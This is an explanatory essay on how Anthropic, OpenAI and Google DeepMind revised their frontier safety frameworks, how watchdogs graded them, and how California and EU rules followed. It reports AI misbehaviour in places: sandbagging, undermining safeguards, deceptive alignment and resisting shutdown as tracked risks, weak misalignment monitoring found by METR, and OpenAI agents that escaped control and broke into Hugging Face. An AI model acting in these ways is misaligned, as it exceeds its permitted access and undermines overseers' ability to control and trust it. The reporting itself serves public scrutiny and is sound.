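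Version 2.2, published on 14 May 2025, raised the same problem more sharply. Version 2.0 had required ASL-3 security to protect against theft by Anthropic's own employees, except highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, as well as any whom a state had compromised. Anthropic reasoned that the biological threat behind ASL-3 comes from many people getting unguarded access to a model, which a universal jailbreak would allow more easily than theft would. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument may be sound, but Anthropic made it eight days before it had to declare that it met the standard, and an outsider could not tell whether the analysis or the deadline had prompted the change.

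### OpenAI's beta and its second version

OpenAI (2023) called its first Preparedness Framework a beta. It covered four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI would use a scorecard to rate each model as low, medium, high or critical in every category, once without safeguards and once with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was high or below.

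OpenAI's Preparedness team ran the tests, kept the scorecard, looked for risks nobody had yet listed and reported monthly to the leadership and the board. Its first head was Aleksander Madry, a computer scientist on leave from MIT. OpenAI moved Madry to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over, then moved to another job in 2025, and at the end of that year the company was advertising for a new head. The 2025 framework does not name the team and gives oversight to the Safety Advisory Group, which works with the leader of the safety organisation.

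In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" levels, saying they had played no practical part in its work. It had previously measured safeguards by rerunning capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. It now called that approach flawed and began to assess each safeguard separately. It also replaced yearly safety drills with continuous attempts to break the safeguards.

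OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The beta version had defined a critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of the dangers needed society-wide solutions. It said it would deal with them through its usage rules, which ban political campaigning and lobbying, and by investigating influence operations.

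OpenAI made five other abilities research categories, which it studies without setting thresholds: acting autonomously over long periods, sandbagging, replicating and adapting without help, undermining safeguards, and assisting with nuclear or radiological weapons. It moved nuclear weapons to this group because it could not study them fully outside a classified setting. It considered the threat models for self-replication too immature to justify closer tracking. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the framework now dealt only with dangers that people had already identified and could measure. He is right that a serious danger cannot trigger a halt if nobody knows how to test for it.

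OpenAI made its critical threshold harder to reach in biology and easier to reach in cybersecurity. Under the beta, a model was critical for biology if it enabled anyone to create a known threat, and OpenAI dropped that condition. In cybersecurity, the beta required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects". Version 2 requires this only for "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI later applied that threshold to Astra.

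OpenAI's change log omitted a change to its testing requirements. The beta had called for tests on versions of a model fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. Version 2 requires tests on a version that seldom refuses, and mentions fine-tuning only as an example for models whose weights OpenAI will release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for cutting the fine-tuning commitment and not listing the change. The framework's rationale is that testing should match the access an attacker is likely to have. That depends on the weights staying secure, because a thief could fine-tune them.

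Sam Coggins and colleagues objected more broadly in a 2025 paper whose title says the framework "does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices". They argued that the text allows the chief executive to release even very dangerous models. The final decision rule does allow this, subject to the board's power to reverse a decision, but the 2023 beta already contained the same rule.

OpenAI said it revised its framework because it was releasing better models more often and with less training, and needed automated tests that could keep up.

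### Google DeepMind's additions

Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024, with capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. It described several grades of security but did not assign one to each capability level. Version 2, published in February 2025, recommended a grade for each level because of the danger from stolen model weights.

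Version 2 also addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control while appearing to cooperate. Google proposed to watch for the reasoning abilities a model would need to do this, and to monitor the model's written reasoning automatically for as long as this remained effective. Version 3, published in September 2025, addressed models that might resist their operators' attempts to direct, modify or shut them down.

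Version 3 of Google's framework also added harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own. The two companies had the same evidence about roughly the same ability and drew opposite conclusions about whether it could cause catastrophic harm. Google treated its manipulation threshold as exploratory, so the companies may differ less in practice than in their written policies. Version 3.1 followed in April 2026.

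### What a company may do if a rival is less careful

A company that stops scaling for safety may lose its lead to one that does not. In 2023, METR advised developers to write some flexibility into their policies for this reason. Under METR's proposal, a developer could continue scaling if it believed the risks from others were unacceptably high and had exhausted every other way of preventing them, including lobbying intensively for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe, and keep working with governments on limits that would bind all developers.

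Anthropic's first policy was stricter than this advice. In a footnote, Anthropic ruled out using other companies' models as the baseline for its own risk, to avoid a "race to the bottom". Its models could not pose a catastrophic risk just because rivals' models already did. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would then loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments.

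A year later the exception was much wider. A footnote in version 2.0 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a threshold, or was about to pass one, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the risk. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. It no longer had to consult a government first. The changelog did not list the new clause.

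OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, with tighter conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released or developed a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own only if three conditions hold:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges that it is making the change.
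- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support that claim.

The third condition sets a minimum level of safeguards, which Anthropic's footnote did not. That minimum is low because it depends on the least careful developer. If two companies had such clauses and each kept its safeguards just stronger than those of a careless third company, all three could end up with weak safeguards even though the first two had kept their commitments. Google's allowance for cases where rivals' public models are less protected is looser than OpenAI's.

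### Anthropic gives up the unilateral pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, effective from 24 February 2026, lists what the company would do on its own separately from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3. The second includes the security needed to stop most state hackers, which the earlier policy had required of Anthropic itself. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

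Anthropic kept a commitment to delay models that could dramatically accelerate AI research or similar fields, but only in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make that argument, it will delay until it matches them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

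Anthropic partly replaced its old commitments with two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months assesses the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it uses only internally. If the company proceeds largely because rivals are just as dangerous, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. In that case, the report must also describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation. This retains much of the openness METR had asked for. But an outside review is required only if the report covers the most capable models and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

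Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but gave three reasons for acting early: its tests were too inconclusive to persuade others of the danger, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the higher safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic said it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

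Holden Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic since the debates of 2023, led the rewrite. He argued that nobody knows enough about the future of AI to choose binding commitments wisely, and that a bad commitment can force a company into actions that do little for safety. The old policy also distorted risk assessment, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have obliged Anthropic to stop, which gave it a strong incentive to find that the model had not.

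That last argument is hard to dismiss, but it applies to every if-then commitment in which the company judges its own tests. Having an outside body judge them would have been another remedy, but Anthropic instead reduced the consequences of an unfavourable result.

Many critics accepted that Anthropic should not pause alone but objected to how it had presented the earlier policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), thanked the company for admitting the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who said that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. In 2023 Evan Hubinger had insisted to a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger now said he had meant only that the policy showed where the lines were,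 not that they would never move.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whose team had scored the companies' policies in 2023, asked whether Anthropic had used the appearance of firm commitments to dismiss critics, recruit staff who cared about safety and argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to regulation. In an exchange reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic employee Drake Thomas conceded that many early statements had made the policy look far more "ironclad" than it was, and called this poor judgement. But he said the purpose had been to make regulation more likely by showing that such rules could work.

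The texts support each side for a different period. Anthropic always reserved the right to amend its policy, and from October 2024 the footnotes made the pause conditional on what rivals did. In 2023, though, the company printed the commitment to pause in bold, rejected the comparison with rivals and wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental". Someone who relied on version 1.0 therefore had good reason to expect a stronger commitment than the one in version 3.0.

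Chris Painter of METR liked the revision's new reporting but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single threshold sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They still came to see the revision more favourably, because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and thought it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. They added that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should be campaigning harder for regulation, since only binding rules would solve the problem it described.

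Anthropic made three smaller revisions that spring. Version 3.1 clarified that the company could still pause whenever it saw fit. Version 3.2 responded to one weakness in the new system by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the company's choice of reviewer. Version 3.3 revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

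## How outsiders checked the promises and lawmakers adopted them

Anthropic's formal provision for outside reviews, added in 2026, was unusual. For most of the period, journalists, watchdogs and researchers worked without one, comparing a company's promises with the documents it published and with what its employees would tell them.

### Missing reports and hurried tests

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and five other companies promised the White House that they would test their models internally and externally before release. They also promised to publish a report with safety test results for each significant new model more powerful than those then available. The Seoul commitments added a general promise of transparency. Neither text set a deadline for publication, and this omission was central to several later disputes.

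OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week. Members of the safety team felt pressure to meet the launch date, and one source said "We basically failed at the process", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had sent launch party invitations before the tests began. A member of its preparedness team told the Post that a week had been enough, but that the company was rethinking its approach. A spokesperson said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*.

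OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) on 8 August, almost three months after the model's launch. Outside testers worked on the model from early March until late June, so some of their work came too late to affect the release. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk, which was low enough for release under its framework, and the framework set no minimum time for testing. OpenAI therefore seems to have followed the framework as written, although a test that has to finish by a fixed launch date is unlikely to delay the launch.

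The next dispute concerned deep research, an OpenAI tool that browses the web and writes reports. OpenAI offered it to subscribers on its most expensive plan on 2 February 2025 and published the system card on 25 February. Critics objected that people had used the tool for three weeks without a public account of its risks. In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had finished its safety tests and governance reviews before the launch. If so, the delay broke no explicit rule, but outsiders could not check the decision to launch until the tool was already in use. The card also contained a serious warning that OpenAI's models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

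That April, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI gave staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, instead of the months it had once allowed. It also reported that some tests used earlier versions of a model than the one released. OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient and that the versions were essentially the same. Again, the framework set no minimum testing period that OpenAI could have breached. Outsiders can see when a system card is missing, but to learn how carefully a company ran its tests, they depend on employees who may know only some of the facts and on company replies they cannot verify.

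OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to developers in the same month without a system card. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The wording of the 2023 promise supports OpenAI, because it covered only models beyond the existing frontier and the company had stronger models. However, GPT-4.1 beat some of those models at programming, and OpenAI alone decided what counted as frontier. Some safety results were available when the model reached ChatGPT a month later. VentureBeat listed a score of 0.23 on an academic jailbreak test, below two other OpenAI models, and 0.96 on jailbreaks written by people. These tests measure how well a model refuses harmful requests, not whether it has a dangerous ability.

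Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" release, published a short model card 22 days later, and added details of its tests for dangerous capabilities on 28 April. Google held that an experimental release did not yet need a card. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports to the Biden administration and again under a G7 code of conduct. Fortune also asked whether British or American government institutes had tested the model, but did not get an answer. The British institute had tested earlier versions of Gemini.

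In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). The campaign group PauseAI published the letter and set out its case in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that testers including the UK AI Security Institute had checked the model, but said it had shared the model with the institute only after the release. A British minister had already been asked about Google's compliance in July, and answered that the government expected all signatories to stand by their agreements (Parallel Parliament, 2025, *Google*).

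The late model card violated the spirit of the Seoul commitments more clearly than their text, which sets no deadline. Labelling the model "experimental" did not limit what the public could do with it. Google came closer to breaching the text when it did not disclose whether governments had tested Gemini, because signatories had promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risk. Giving the British institute access only after release broke no explicit rule, because signatories had agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate".

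### Scores and grades

Several groups also rated the companies. SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Simeon Campos, grades how well a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how well it governs that process. Its first ratings, in October 2024, used a scale of 0 to 5, and Anthropic scored highest with 2.2. SaferAI cut that to 1.9 after version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced some precise commitments with more general ones. In July 2025 it switched to percentages and gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%.

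AI Lab Watch, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started in 2024, also scored companies in percentages and ranked Anthropic first. Its criteria included risk assessment, protection against misuse and scheming models, security, safety research and information sharing. The scores reflected companies' actions as well as their policies, but they relied heavily on one person's view of which actions mattered.

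The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader. An independent panel of experts grades each company on the American school scale, from F (0) to A (4.0). The summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The last column gives the grades for safety frameworks alone (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2026).

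| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 (score) | Frameworks, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ (2.66) | B- |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ (1.32) | C- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F (0.65) | D |

In July 2025, SaferAI rated Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute's index gave Google a C- and Meta a D. SaferAI graded risk management, mostly as the companies had described it in writing. The institute also graded how models behave in use and how much companies disclose, areas in which Meta has remained weak. In 2026, Meta received a D- for current harms and Google a C. Readers could therefore reasonably prefer SaferAI's ranking for comparing the companies' policies and the institute's for comparing how responsibly they behave overall.

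Because a company's overall grade is a broad average, it can also hold steady or rise when the company weakens a single promise. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), reviewers for the 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic still kept its C+, and Meta's grade rose. Comparisons over time are also imprecise because the institute changes its indicators between editions. Companies supply part of the evidence themselves. Cumming's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (2025) reports that five of them answered the institute's survey for the first time for the December 2025 edition.

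None of the scores certifies that a particular model is safe, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out. A rater can grade a promised safeguard without knowing whether the company has switched it on. For example, from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on its contractors' chats, 133 million in all, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The public learned of this because Anthropic disclosed it in its August 2026 risk report.

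### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

A reviewer with access to unpublished material can find some of what raters miss. Anthropic first tried this kind of review with METR in 2025, on a pilot report in which the company argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and did the same for a report on Claude Opus 4.6 the following spring.

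In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. In its original review, METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim.

In October 2026 METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the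 public evidence suggested.

Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, which is a strong argument for this kind of review. But METR sees only what Anthropic chooses to share, and readers must trust METR about evidence they cannot see. The October review also covered only one section of one company's report. If a reviewer accepts a low estimate mainly because the models are not yet capable enough, the estimate will need to be checked again with each stronger model.

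### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature tried to make safety policies compulsory in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* (Myrow, 2024) described the bill's aim as preventing AI-induced "catastrophes". The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety and security protocol, follow it, build in a way to shut the model down and hire an independent auditor every year.

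SB 1047 also went beyond the companies' own rules. It required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. A court could therefore have found a company's policy too weak even if the company had followed it perfectly. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

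Pho (2026) recalled in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening in the debate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards even to basic functions, regardless of whether a company used the model in a high-risk setting.

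Newsom then convened a group of experts, who recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on their report. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that this approach relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check their claims. Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after the veto. Most of its duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million a year whose models pass the same computing threshold as in SB 1047. The law therefore still singled out the largest models, despite Newsom's earlier objection, and differed from SB 1047 more in what it required of their developers.

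They must publish a safety framework and follow it, explain any significant change within 30 days, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, report critical safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not define an acceptable level of risk or require a company to stop at any particular threshold. An earlier draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributed the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

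### The European code

The European Union had taken a more detailed approach in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A company that signs it must send its framework to the EU's AI Office and assess at least four dangers: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It must define levels of risk in advance and put a model on the market only if it finds the risk acceptable. It must also submit a report on each model, report serious incidents and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators.

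The Code specifies which dangers companies must consider and much of the procedure, which SB 53 leaves largely to the developer. It does not set a complete safety standard, because each company still decides what risk is acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

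OpenAI (2025) asked California in August to treat any developer that had signed the Code, or a safety agreement with a federal agency, as also complying with the state's rules.

| | SB 1047 | EU Code and AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | Duties from August 2025; enforcement powers scheduled for August 2026 | January 2026 |
| Basis | Company's own protocol, plus a legal standard of care | Company's own framework, with prescribed risks and procedures | Company's own framework |
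| Outside check | Annual audit | AI Office; independent evaluators, with exceptions | Reports to the state; no audit |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training; 30% for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws on safety frameworks and incident reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares these laws with California's.

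### The first year under SB 53

The first public accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards its own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required protections against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging safety work. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that The Midas Project had misread the framework, but also called the wording "ambiguous". It said the protections applied only if a model could also act autonomously over long periods. Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, replied that SB 53 required so little of companies that a violation would be "especially embarrassing". The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's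 laws.

OpenAI had less room to argue about the wording of its Frontier Governance Framework, which it published for regulators in May. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in the four areas the EU Code prescribes. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI then released GPT-5.6, first as a preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counted at least three violations that year. It stressed the missing assessments of loss of control, which OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category.

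OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit the regulations. That is a weak answer to the specific complaint, since the newer document promised the tiers. The two accusations also show that a law that makes companies follow their own rules gives them an awkward incentive to keep those rules vague. OpenAI was more exposed in September, when its promise was precise, than in February, when it could defend itself because its promise was vague.

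SB 53's incident reporting also had a gap. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but according to Pho, the state concluded that the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident mainly when it causes death or injury. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had earlier opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it.

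California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of the attack and subpoenaed OpenAI in September. On 16 November he sued under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. It also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of withholding details from investigators.

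The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising careful monitoring and secure test environments while failing to follow its own internal policies. If the court accepts that argument, companies could be liable under ordinary consumer law for breaking safety promises, whatever SB 53 requires. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight of AI* (Barmann, 2026) quotes OpenAI's response that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has found. The state is asking for civil penalties and a court order to stop the risky testing.
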